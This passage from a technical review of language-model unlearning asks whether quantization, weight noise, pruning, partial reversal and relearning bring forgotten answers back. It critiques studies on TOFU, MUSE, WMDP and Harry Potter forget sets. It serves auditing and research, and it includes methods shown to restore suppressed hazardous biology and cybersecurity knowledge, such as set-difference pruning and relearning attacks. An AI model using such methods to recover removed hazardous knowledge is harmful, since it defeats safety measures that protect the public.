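Some of the results still fit the same-bucket account better. In *QUAIL*, gradient difference cut the retain score to 0.7, and rounding to 4 bits raised it to 49.0, slightly above the quantized original's 47.7. Zhang and colleagues saw RMU's retain score on the books rise from 0.0 to 41.8 after rounding. Noise rarely repairs a broken model, so these two results look more as if rounding removed most of the update. That could happen if the weights are not evenly spread or if the changes are concentrated in weights far from a bucket's edge.

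An auditor can measure directly whether rounding removed the update, by comparing the difference between the two quantized models with the difference before rounding:

$$c = \frac{\langle\, Q(W_{\text{unlearned}}) - Q(W_{\text{original}}),\ \Delta W \,\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|^2}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matrices entry by entry and summing the results. A value near 1 means that rounding kept the average shift, and a value near 0 means that rounding erased the update, as it would if the same-bucket explanation were correct. One large matrix has enough weights to estimate this value precisely.

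To test the effect on behavior, the auditor can add the unrounded update to the quantized original weights and run this hybrid at 16 bits. The hybrid has the whole update and all the rounding errors of the quantized original. If it still doesn't give the unlearned answers but the ordinary 4-bit unlearned model does, rounding the update caused the recovery. If both models give the answers, the original's rounding errors are enough to cause the recovery on their own. Zhang and colleagues ran neither test, so the cause of their result is still unknown.

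### Tests in which the answers stayed away

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026, first posted in May 2025) reports a 4-bit test that seems to contradict these results. The test used plain gradient ascent on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row at a learning rate of 0.000006. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0% and stayed there after rounding to 4 bits. The model's internal activations also stayed about as far from the original's, at a distance of 31.7 before rounding and 32.2 after.

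The model had almost certainly collapsed. Xu and colleagues describe its state as catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on the retain set also fails. They don't list its retain accuracy with the 4-bit test, but they do list retain accuracy for the same method and number of requests at nearby learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.000005, retain accuracy was 6.2%, down from 65.5%, and the model solved none of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark. At 0.000003, retain accuracy was 14.4%.

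The result agrees with the first test on MUSE, where plain gradient ascent also stayed at zero after rounding. It doesn't show that a usable model stays unlearned after quantization. Xu and colleagues' NPO run at 0.000005 would have been a better test of that, since it lowered forget accuracy to 50.1% and kept 52.3% on the retain set and nearly all of the model's commonsense accuracy, but they report the 4-bit test only for gradient ascent.

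Collapse alone doesn't prevent recovery, though, since the broken RMU and gradient-difference models described above recovered at 4 bits. A likelier reason is that a hundred rounds of a loss without a stopping point may have moved the weights far enough for the change to exceed the rounding errors. Measuring the weight difference would test this.

The baselines of Abitante and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the first results. Their paper proposes adapters as a cure for recovery, but their ordinary full fine-tuning runs show hardly any recovery to cure. These are both groups' scores on the Harry Potter novels for full fine-tuning with gradient difference:

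| Group | Verbatim: full, 4-bit | Forget questions: full, 4-bit | Retain questions: full, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.0, 17.9 | 2.9, 33.7 | 44.2, 51.9 |
| Abitante and colleagues | 0.0, 0.0 | 36.3, 28.8 | 68.7, 53.8 |

In the second row, rounding lowered every score that was above zero. The original model's retain score fell just as much, from 69.6 to 51.1, so the drop is an ordinary effect of 4-bit storage, not the failure of full fine-tuning that Abitante and colleagues describe. Their two NPO baselines with a retain term still had verbatim scores above 50 at full precision, so they had forgotten little that rounding could bring back.

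The two groups used the same benchmark and the same named method, but their models scored very differently on the forget questions before any rounding (2.9 and 36.3). Both groups tuned the weight of the retain loss by search and may have settled on different trade-offs. Recovery at 4 bits therefore depends on the particular checkpoint, and an auditor can't infer it from the name of the method.

Two newer methods also passed the test without any special treatment for quantization. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding reduced utility somewhat.

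*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compared its unlearned model with quantized versions of the original model and of a model retrained without the news articles to be forgotten. Rounding to 4 bits raised the unlearned model's score on questions about those articles from 19.4 to 28.8. This was still below the quantized retrained model's 35.4 and the quantized original's 54.3, so the increase alone does not show partial recovery of the forgotten answers.

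### Larger updates in fewer modules

If small updates cause the recovery, larger ones should prevent it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method called SURE, which raises the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001. To limit the damage, SURE trains only some of the model's modules, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block. It scores each module i before training by the size of its forget-loss gradient:

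$$s_i = \left\| \nabla_{\theta_i} L_{\text{forget}} \right\|$$

Only the modules with the highest scores get updates, and the rest stay frozen. Depending on the method and dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained the top 10%, 5% or 1%. On the Harry Potter novels, SURE nearly eliminated the jump in verbatim scores:

| Method | Verbatim, usual: full, 4-bit | Verbatim, SURE: full, 4-bit | Retain questions, usual: full, 4-bit | Retain questions, SURE: full, 4-bit |
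|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.0, 17.9 | 0.0, 0.0 | 44.2, 51.9 | 49.3, 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 23.8, 75.6 | 16.6, 16.4 | 51.9, 51.3 | 46.5, 35.5 |
| NPO with retain training | 3.2, 66.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 57.0, 53.2 | 46.1, 43.2 |
| NPO with KL | 22.6, 70.9 | 17.6, 16.1 | 50.9, 50.4 | 49.4, 34.9 |

The full-precision scores differ from those in the paper's main results for three of the four usual methods, while the 4-bit scores are identical. The two sets of full-precision scores can't both come from the models that produced the 4-bit scores, so the exact size of the jump at 4 bits is uncertain, though it is large with either set.

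SURE's main drawback is lower utility at 4 bits. With the KL penalty, retain scores dropped to about 35, compared with about 51 for the usual methods. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the usual methods regained utility at 4 bits as their unlearning was undone. SURE still scored 4 to 16 points below the quantized original model's 50.5. Gradient difference with SURE also fell from 6.7 to 0.0 on general trivia questions.

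The knowledge did not always disappear along with the wording. At 4 bits, NPO with KL and SURE scored 36.9 on the forget questions, the same as the quantized original. On the news articles, SURE's privacy scores stayed close to the original model's, so an attacker could still tell that the articles had been in the training data. For example, one score was −99.5, compared with −99.8 for the original, on a scale where 0 matches a retrained model.

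Choosing which modules to update did help. When Zhang and colleagues used the same high learning rate on the whole model, the retain score fell to 1.6 or lower for three of the four methods. The fourth, NPO with retain training, kept a retain score of 54.2, higher than with SURE, but its trivia score fell from 7.3 to 3.0.

### Merging adapters before rounding

Abitante and colleagues train low-rank adapters at learning rates of 0.0001 or higher, merge them into the model and then quantize the result. If a developer instead quantizes the original model and keeps the adapter separate at 16 bits, quantization doesn't round the update, so the test shows nothing about merged weights. An auditor should test the model in the form that people will run.

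Their best result is for gradient ascent with KL on the Harry Potter novels. At 4 bits, the adapter version scored 0.1 for verbatim text and 0.0 on the forget questions. It scored 50.3 on the retain questions, about the same as the quantized original. Full fine-tuning with the same loss scored 23.6 on the forget questions and 44.1 on the retain questions. A retrained model would score well above 0.0 on the forget questions, so the adapter version may have learned to avoid the topic.

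The other results are weaker. The paper's largest utility gain at 4 bits, from 50.2 to 58.1, is for NPO with retain training on the same books. The adapter cut the verbatim score from 41.2 to 20.3, but the score on the forget questions was 36.6, as high as the quantized original model's. On the news articles, NPO removed less memorized text with adapters than with full fine-tuning, leaving a verbatim score of 37.8 instead of 23.9.

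A model with a merged adapter can score nearly the same at 16 and 4 bits either because the unlearning survives rounding or because there was little unlearning to undo. Comparing it with the quantized original distinguishes these cases. On the news articles, gradient difference with an adapter scored 40.2 for verbatim text at 4 bits, while the quantized original scored 46.4, so the model still retained most of the text.

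Abitante and colleagues attribute the robustness to updates large enough to cross bucket edges, but they don't report the size of the merged updates. Low rank might also help. Rounding errors spread over all the directions of a matrix, while an adapter puts its whole update into a few, so the update's largest singular values can stand out from the rounding error even if most individual weights stay in the same bucket. Comparing the adapter's singular values with those of the rounding error would test this.

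### Training with quantization in mind

A developer can also include quantization in the unlearning loss. *QUAIL* adds a term that pushes the unlearned model's logits z′ away from the original model's logits z on forget text:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2} - |z'_k - z_k|\right)$$

The sum runs over the K tokens in the vocabulary, and the term reaches zero once every logit has moved by at least one half. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit, so a gap of this size doesn't require weight changes large enough to cross bucket edges, although *QUAIL* argues that it does. NPO already makes answers thousands of times less likely with changes of about 0.00002 per weight. Despite its name, *QUAIL*'s method never rounds the weights during training, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of quantization.

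The paper claims in its abstract that forgetting survives at 4 bits, but its results on the news articles don't support this. At 4 bits, gradient difference had a verbatim score of 24.4 without the new term and scores from 24.2 to 37.0 with it, over ten settings. The recommended setting scored 35.0, and the quantized original scored 36.2. Two settings have identical 4-bit scores on all four measures, to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

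Khan and Sohel do put the rounding into the training loop. Their method computes the forget loss with weights rounded to 4 bits, so an update that disappears in rounding doesn't lower the loss. Rounding is flat almost everywhere and would give a gradient of zero, so the method uses a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. It rounds the weights when computing the model's output but treats rounding as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

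$$\text{output uses } Q(w), \qquad \frac{\partial Q(w)}{\partial w} \text{ is set to } 1$$

They also found the clearest sign of a trade-off, as no method they tested combined strong forgetting, high utility and robustness to 4-bit rounding. In a dense search over settings, retain accuracy collapsed abruptly once a model became robust, and further tuning didn't restore it. They ran these tests on quantized models with adapters, so the trade-off may differ for full fine-tuning.

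*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* claims much more robust forgetting on MUSE at comparable utility, across several unlearning losses. Its method uses second derivatives of the loss to guide unlearning toward flatter regions of the loss landscape, and gradients to choose which layers to update. The result conflicts with the abrupt collapse that Khan and Sohel describe, but the benchmarks and training set-ups differ. The fairest test would be to run both methods on the same model, with a quantized original and a quantized retrained model as controls.

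## Testing with noise, pruning and partial reversal of the update

The number format determines how far quantization moves the weights, so an auditor has few options between harmless 8-bit rounding and damaging 4-bit rounding. The auditor can adjust the size of the disturbance in three other tests, which add random noise, set some weights to zero, or shrink the update so that the model moves back toward the original. None of them involves training. For each test, the auditor plots the forget and retain scores against the size of the disturbance.

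### What to plot

Researchers have to measure the retain score at every step because a broken model also fails the forget questions. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), for example, a model scored zero on the forget set after gradient ascent only because it could no longer write coherently about anything. A disturbance that partly repairs such a model raises both scores. If the forget score rises while the retain score stays level, the disturbance has reversed some of the forgetting.

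Accuracy alone can miss a partial return of the answers. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each one. Some facts that the model had learned from repeated statements later stopped appearing in its answers to any test question, yet they kept about 69% of the gain in log-probability measured just after the model learned them. Later training, not an unlearning method, had displaced these facts, but an unlearned model could have the same gap between accuracy and log-probability, so the auditor should plot both.

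### Adding random noise

For a weight matrix with n entries, the noisy version is

$$W' = W_{\text{unlearned}} + \rho\,\frac{\|W_{\text{unlearned}}\|_F}{\sqrt{n}}\,Z$$

where Z holds independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution and ρ is the noise level. At ρ = 0.1, the noise is about a tenth of the matrix's typical weight. Scaling the noise to each matrix keeps it from swamping those with small weights. Noise of 0.002 is mild for Qwen2.5-14B, where a typical MLP weight is about 0.021, but severe for Zephyr, where it is about 0.003.

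The auditor raises ρ from zero until the retain score collapses, using several random draws at each level. As in the quantization test, the original and retrained models serve as controls and get the same treatment. Noise can raise a very low forget score just by stopping the model from avoiding the topic, so only a rise above the noisy retrained model's score is evidence of stored knowledge.

*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) illustrates why the control matters with a synthetic experiment, though on correcting a model's logits rather than on unlearning. It damaged a small model by adding random noise to the weights, then fitted a simple correction to the model's outputs using text with a shifted distribution. The correction seemed to recover 47% of the loss, but a correction also improved the undamaged model, and subtracting that improvement left 30%.

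Noise could plausibly undo suppression because unlearning updates are small. On TOFU, NPO changed the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama by an estimated 0.11% of their norm, so noise at ρ = 0.05 would be about 45 times as large as the update. Stored knowledge can survive noise of that size. In the Qwen test described earlier, it survived noise about a tenth as large as the typical MLP weight.

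Adding noise to the weights doesn't subtract the unlearning update. In a linear layer, the average output over many draws of noise is the same as the unlearned model's output without noise. The answers can return only if noise damages the suppression more than the knowledge. For example, the suppression might depend on a few neurons that detect forget text and block the answer. Noise could disable these neurons while the knowledge survives because it is spread over many weights.

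If the suppression is robust, noise will destroy the knowledge before it removes the suppression. A low-rank update, for example, can stand out from noise of the same norm. Suppression and knowledge could also depend on the same weights, so that noise destroys both at once. A forget score that stays flat as noise increases is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

The curvature formula given earlier for rounding errors gives a more precise condition. Let R be the loss on the forgotten answers, so that a lower R means the model is more likely to give them. Small random noise lowers R, on average, only if the trace of R's second derivatives is negative, as it is near a peak of R. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* derives the same formula for noise in a model's activations. It assumes that the loss curves upward, so that noise raises it, but notes that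 the sign would flip at a local maximum. To support this assumption, the paper shows that RMU and its variants raised the loss on forget examples. This doesn't settle the sign, because the loss would also be higher at a peak. Gradient ascent increases R, so a peak is at least possible.

A limited search found no study that adds random noise to the weights of an unlearned language model and then tests for the forgotten answers. The quantization results can't substitute for this test, because an original weight and its unlearned version can round to the same value, while independent noise preserves the difference between them on average.

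The nearest experiment, also in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, adds noise to the hidden states entering a layer and measures how much the layer's Jacobian (the derivatives of its output with respect to its input) changes. On biology text from the WMDP forget set, layer 8 of the unlearned models was less sensitive to noise than layer 8 of the original model. This doesn't suggest that the suppression is fragile, but the experiment didn't add noise to the weights or check whether the answers returned.

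### Weight changes found by training

*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, tests whether a small change to the weights can restore what a model has forgotten. It uses gradient descent on 10% of the forgotten class's training data to search for a change, no larger than a fixed distance η, that restores the class. This is closer to relearning with a distance limit than to a random-noise test.

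Most of their models are image classifiers. The unlearning experiments use ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The researchers altered the images in some classes to make them hard to learn from. They then made the networks unlearn one class at a time, using gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the remaining classes, or influence functions, which estimate how the weights would differ without the unwanted data.

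After unlearning by gradient ascent or influence functions, the search restored accuracy on the forgotten class almost to its original level. After fine-tuning on the remaining classes, a search at a distance of 0.4 left accuracy close to that of a retrained model searched the same way, and a search at 0.8 left it below the retrained model's. The results were similar for altered and clean classes. Zhang, Xia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning caused deeper forgetting because it used more retain data and more steps.

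The distance of 0.4 is small, at about 0.00012 per weight in a network with 11 million weights. But gradient descent can concentrate the whole change in useful directions. Random noise of the same length has a typical component of only η/√n along any one direction, so it would have to be about 3,300 times as long to move the network equally far in that direction (calculated). The classifier results therefore don't predict the effect of random noise, even in the same network.

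Mistral-7B, the only language model in the study, is a poor test of forgetting. Zhang, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned it on altered text for sentiment and toxicity tasks, then tried to make it forget three of them. On the third task, accuracy rose from 76.1% to between 79.6% and 80.7% after unlearning, compared with 66.1% for a retrained model, so there was no forgetting to reverse. Modest weight changes restored the first task, which had looked forgotten, but fine-tuning on the retain data had lowered accuracy on it only from 78.8% to 75.6%, and the retrained model still scored 69.3%.

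Zhang, Xia and colleagues also give a bound that turns random-noise measurements into a guarantee. Suppose the auditor adds noise with standard deviation σ to the unlearned weights many times and records the forget scores. If someone then shifts the weights by any distance up to η and adds the same kind of noise, the median score cannot exceed the following quantile of the recorded scores:

$$\text{quantile} = \Phi\left(\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

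where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a shift as long as σ, the limit is the 84th percentile of the recorded scores. For a shift of 3σ, it is the 99.9th.

In a language model, the guarantee covers only very small changes to the weights. If σ is 0.002, a tenth of a typical weight of 0.02, a shift of 3σ has a length of 0.006. NPO moved the 1-billion-parameter Llama by 0.748 on average, about 125 times as far, so the guarantee would not cover a return to the original model (calculated).

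### Removing weights

Pruning can be used to unlearn, as in the selective pruning described earlier, but it can also test a model unlearned by another method. The auditor prunes the model and checks whether the forgotten answers return. The simplest version of the test zeroes the smallest weights in each matrix. The auditor raises the share of weights zeroed and plots the forget and retain scores, pruning the original and retrained models by the same rule for comparison.

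Pruning the smallest weights removes a larger share of a diffuse update than of the original weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution and the update is spread evenly over them, zeroing the smallest 20% removes about 20% of the update's squared norm but only 0.4% of the original weights' squared norm (calculated). The remaining 80% of the update may still be enough to suppress the unlearned answers.

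A more targeted test is *set-difference pruning*, which Łucki and colleagues used in 2024 to study whether unlearned models still held hazardous knowledge. The method identifies neurons that matter for forget text but not for general text, and sets them to zero. If those neurons only suppress answers, removing them should bring the answers back.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* applied this test to versions of Zephyr unlearned on WMDP. These are the accuracies in percent, where guessing would give about 25, with neurons chosen using forget text on the same topic as the questions:

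| Model | Biology: before, after pruning | Cybersecurity: before, after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5, – | 44.3, – |
| RMU | 28.0, 57.7 | 28.6, 40.6 |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4, 57.0 | 27.9, 41.3 |
| NPO with KL | 28.8, 56.4 | 25.6, 40.6 |
| DPO with KL | 29.1, 53.9 | 25.1, 35.3 |

For RMU, pruning restored 81% of the accuracy lost on biology and 76% of that lost on cybersecurity (calculated). Biology accuracy also rose to 53.9% when the neurons to prune were chosen using only cybersecurity text. The same neurons may therefore cause much of the suppression on both topics.

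The paper tried 25 settings for each test and reported the highest accuracy, so its scores are somewhat too high. With more than a thousand biology questions, picking the best setting would add about three points by luck (calculated), which can't explain a gain of nearly 30. General damage to the model can't explain the gain either, because it normally pushes accuracy toward chance.

The experiment's table has no pruned version of the original model, so we can't tell whether the remaining gap of about seven points on biology reflects lost knowledge or damage from pruning. It also has no general-knowledge scores for the pruned models. Another missing control is a pruned model that never learned the hazardous material, which would test whether using forget text to choose neurons can itself teach the model some answers. No such version of Zephyr exists, but an auditor could run this control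 on TOFU.

Even without these controls, the result is strong evidence that much of the knowledge remained in the weights. Pruning adds no weights from the original model and involves no further training, so most of the regained accuracy must come from knowledge the unlearned model still contained.

### Scaling the update back

For partial reversal, the auditor keeps only a fraction t of the update:

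$$W(t) = W_{\text{original}} + t\,\Delta W$$

Partial reversal interpolates between the original model's weights, at t = 0, and the unlearned model's weights, at t = 1. The auditor lowers t from 1 in small steps and plots the forget and retain scores at each one. Because the original model gives the answers, they must return by the time t reaches 0, whatever unlearning did, so only the shape of the curve is informative.

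The shape can reveal general damage, because the forget and retain scores then recover together.

It can't distinguish suppression from removal, however. Suppose a stored fact adds an amount m to the score of the right answer. One method erases the fact, and another leaves it in place but adds −m through different weights. If both effects scale with the update, the contribution along the path is the same:

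$$m - tm = (1-t)\,m$$

Partial reversal puts back the missing fact in the first model and weakens the cancellation in the second. Pruning the weights that add −m would restore the answer only in the second model, so a successful pruning test is more informative than a successful partial reversal.

The value of t at which the answers return also depends on the size of the update. If they return at t = 0.6, doubling the update in the same direction lowers that value to 0.3 without removing any more knowledge. The auditor should therefore multiply t by the norm of the update. This gives the distance from the original model at which the answers disappear, which in this example is the same for both updates.

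Accuracy may return abruptly only because of how the test scores answers. If unlearning has made an answer 59,000 times less likely, and its log-probability changes linearly with t, then halfway back the answer is still about 240 times less likely than under the original model (calculated). The log-probability rises steadily, but accuracy can jump when the right answer becomes the most likely one.

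*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) mixed the weights from before and after unlearning and measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of a text a model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. Extraction strength changed fairly smoothly, and mostly in one direction, as the mixing fraction increased.

That experiment was meant to compare methods fairly. One method may appear to forget more only because it does more damage, so the paper mixes back enough of the original weights to give all methods the same retain performance, then compares what they have forgotten. *GRU* (2025) later used this procedure to compare its own method with gradient ascent and NPO when each kept 85%, 90% or 95% of the original utility, and reported better forget quality for its own method at every level. The comparison shows how much a method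 forgets for a given loss of utility, but a developer would not release the mixed models, so an auditor still has to test the released weights.

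## Relearning speed and the path between the original and the unlearned model

In a relearning test, the auditor trains the unlearned model further and checks at intervals whether the forgotten answers return. Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, rather than at random as noise does, so it can undo suppression that survives the other tests. But training can also teach a model answers it no longer stores, so the auditor has to distinguish the return of stored knowledge from ordinary learning.

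### What to train on and what to hold out

| Training data | Test questions | Other reasons why the answers might return |
|---|---|---|
| The whole forget set | The forget set | The model learns the answers anew |
| Part of the forget set | The rest of the forget set | Facts in one part help the model guess facts in the other |
| Retain data | The forget set | The retain data contains related facts, or training repairs general damage |
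| Unrelated text | The forget set | Training repairs general damage |

Training on the whole forget set is the weakest test of removal. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did this for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00002, which reversed much of the forgetting produced by both their own method and a rival. Such a test can rank methods, but it can't show that the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model.

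Holding out part of the forget set reduces this problem. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained an unlearned model on two of five topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The paper concludes that little came back beyond what the training data supplied. In another relearning run, one of its forget-set scores rose to 58%, and the paper acknowledges that the method is still vulnerable to training on harmless data.

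An auditor who uses unrelated text has to decide how unrelated it should be. *BLUR* (2025) grades its training data by relevance. For the Harry Potter books, the grades run from paragraphs about the character, through generated text about wizards and magic, to 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum placeholder text. However, topic may not be the right measure of relatedness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the hidden driver of recovery, so text on a different subject may still bring answers back if its sentences are structured like those in the forget set.

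### The retrained model as a control

Under the standard in *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), an unlearned model passes the test if it does no better on held-out forget examples than the retrained model after both receive the same further training. The auditor can compute recovery as in the quantization test, scoring the original, unlearned and retrained models after the same number of training steps.

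Plotting recovery against the number of steps shows how fast the model relearns. A fast rise is ambiguous without the retrained model's score, because a model that never saw the forget set may also learn the answers quickly from related facts or the question format.

Choi and colleagues unlearned 10% of a dataset, then trained the model on a random tenth of that forget set and tracked extraction strength. Extraction strength stayed low throughout in the retrained control, so a clear rise in an unlearned model suggested that it still stored the content. Of the losses they tested, NPO ended with the lowest extraction strength. NPO with SOAP, the optimizer that did well in their earlier comparison, stayed close to the retrained model for the whole run. RMU rebounded more sharply with AdamW than with SOAP.

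The control can also reverse a conclusion. *UNO* (2025) ran the test on image generators, training each on 20 examples for 50 steps and counting how many generated images belonged to the forgotten class. Every unlearned model produced fewer such images than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so small differences mean little.

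A model that unlearning has broken can look resistant to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been unlearned on WMDP with different methods. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and the Adaptive RMU version regained 30. Versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little. So did versions that unlearning had barely changed, because they had little to regain. The auditor should therefore report the scores before and after relearning, not only the gain, along with the retain scores.

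### Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts

For knowledge from pretraining, there is usually no retrained model to compare against. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, worked around this by choosing facts that are nearly independent of each other. They unlearned all the facts, trained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the exact year of one event hardly helps a model guess the year of another, so a high score on the held-out facts has to come from information still in the weights.

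Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into categories that share little information, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. A fourth set contained random birthdays of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. The held-out part of each set had 157 questions.

They unlearned Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain text, while relearning and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model couldn't pass by suppressing the facts in only one format. The main results cover runs that cost the model at most 5% of its retain accuracy. Deeb and Roger measured recovery as

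$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after relearning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. For the facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate above 88%. The abstract states the figure as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but it is a lower limit rather than an average, and its denominator is the original model after further training.

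The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 60% and guessing gives 25%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 42%. In that case, a rate of 88% means an accuracy of 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original (calculated), so the model has still recovered most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, but relearning still recovered the years of events. The retain loss was therefore not what stopped these methods from removing the facts.

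For the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training, so if the original knew nearly all of them, the two methods left little to recover. An early version of the paper reported that relearning recovered the birthdays too, but its dataset contained duplicate names with different dates, and fixing this error reversed the result.

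Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This supports the earlier caution about applying TOFU and MUSE results to knowledge from pretraining. However, they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and its random birthdays may be easier to erase than connected facts for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

To check that the test can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly contained some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The early layers still held the facts, but accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to keep was 82%. Relearning quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

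A failed attempt at relearning is weaker evidence than a successful one. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, training on some facts might not expose the others. The attempt may also fail because the learning rate is wrong. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. Only some settings worked, but after a wide search over learning rates and numbers of epochs, they matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. An auditor who searches for the best setting should run the same search on the control models, since picking the highest of many scores raises the result a little by luck.

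### Newer results with the same test

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* repeated the test in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B. Besides RMU, it used MLP Breaking, a loss that makes MLP outputs on forget text perpendicular to the original ones. These are the accuracies in percent on the WMDP cybersecurity questions:

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
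| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with both filters | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with loss filter | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with gradient filter | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with both filters | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The ordinary methods still failed almost completely, as they had in 2024. With both filters, MLP Breaking left the model scoring about seven points above guessing and kept nearly all of its general knowledge.

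The filters come from an explanation of why relearning is fast. Activations on forget text vary mostly along a few dominant directions, and the paper found that unlearning changes the activations mainly along these. Relearning then reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%. Its simplified theory predicts that the share of the change reversed along direction k after T steps is

$$\text{share reversed}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

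where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning reverses only about 2% of the change along the weaker direction by the time it has reversed 90% along the stronger one (calculated).

The loss filter removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss, and the gradient filter removes them from the gradients. The loss filter is the paper's own proposal, but on MLP Breaking it lowered the relearned accuracy by only 4 points when used alone, compared with 19 for the older gradient filter. The results support the explanation, but most of that support comes from the gradient filter. The experiments also did not include a model that never learned the material, so it is unclear how much of the last seven points came from stored knowledge.

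### Image classifiers that relearn from retain data alone

Siddiqui and colleagues worked with image classifiers because these are small enough to retrain. Their main model was a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The forget set held 500 images, drawn either from the airplane class or from all ten classes.

The test is informative only for some images. A model recognizes an ordinary picture of an airplane whether or not it trained on that picture. The retrained model already scored close to 100% on such typical images and on images picked at random, which left little to relearn. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose atypical images, which models tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. The retrained model scored just under 50% on the atypical airplanes.

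They then trained each model on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images and tested it on the other forgotten images. With no forgotten images in the training data, the retrained model's accuracy stayed the same, while that of several unlearned models rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. These included models unlearned with SCRUB, which pushes the outputs on forget images away from the original model's, with Circuit Breakers, which changes internal activations much as RMU does, and with a method that assigns random labels to the forget images. Relearning took 10 epochs, compared with 100 for unlearning at the same learning rate.

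The retrained model received the same retain images and didn't improve, so the recovery must have come from something left in the unlearned models rather than from those images. The effect was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test images, which the model hadn't trained on, and the gap closed as they added forgotten images.

One older method, which fine-tunes on the retain set with strong weight decay (pulling all weights steadily toward zero), resisted relearning better, but only after a long run. After 30 epochs of unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was 78%, and training on retain data raised it to 94%. After 100 epochs, accuracy was 42%, and training on retain data still raised it by 24 points, to 66%.

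The results held on CIFAR-100 and on a larger network, but they are less clear on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution images. For the retrained model after relearning, the paper reports close to 50% in its text but 64% in its table. SCRUB rose from 86% to 93% on Imagenette, so it had forgotten little before relearning.

Other tests did not detect the problem. A simple membership attack, which tries to tell training images from new ones, succeeded 52% of the time against SCRUB, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Quantization didn't restore accuracy on the forgotten images either. That accuracy stayed level as the number of bits fell, until the models collapsed near 8 bits. A model that passes a quantization test can therefore still fail a relearning test.

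### Distances and barriers between the original and the unlearned model

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that predicts which models will relearn, and one candidate was the distance between the original and the unlearned weights. The methods easiest to undo by relearning had moved the weights only a little, and the more resistant ones had moved them further. Fine-tuning on the retain set without weight decay or a similar penalty failed to unlearn at all.

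The other candidate was a *loss barrier*, a stretch in the middle of the straight line between the two models where the model gets worse than at either end. Partial reversal follows the same line. Two models with no barrier between them lie in the same *basin*, a connected region of weights with low loss. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy along the line and found a barrier between the original and the retrained model, even though both had started from the same random weights. They also found one for the method with weight decay but none for SCRUB, so SCRUB's model was still in the original's basin.

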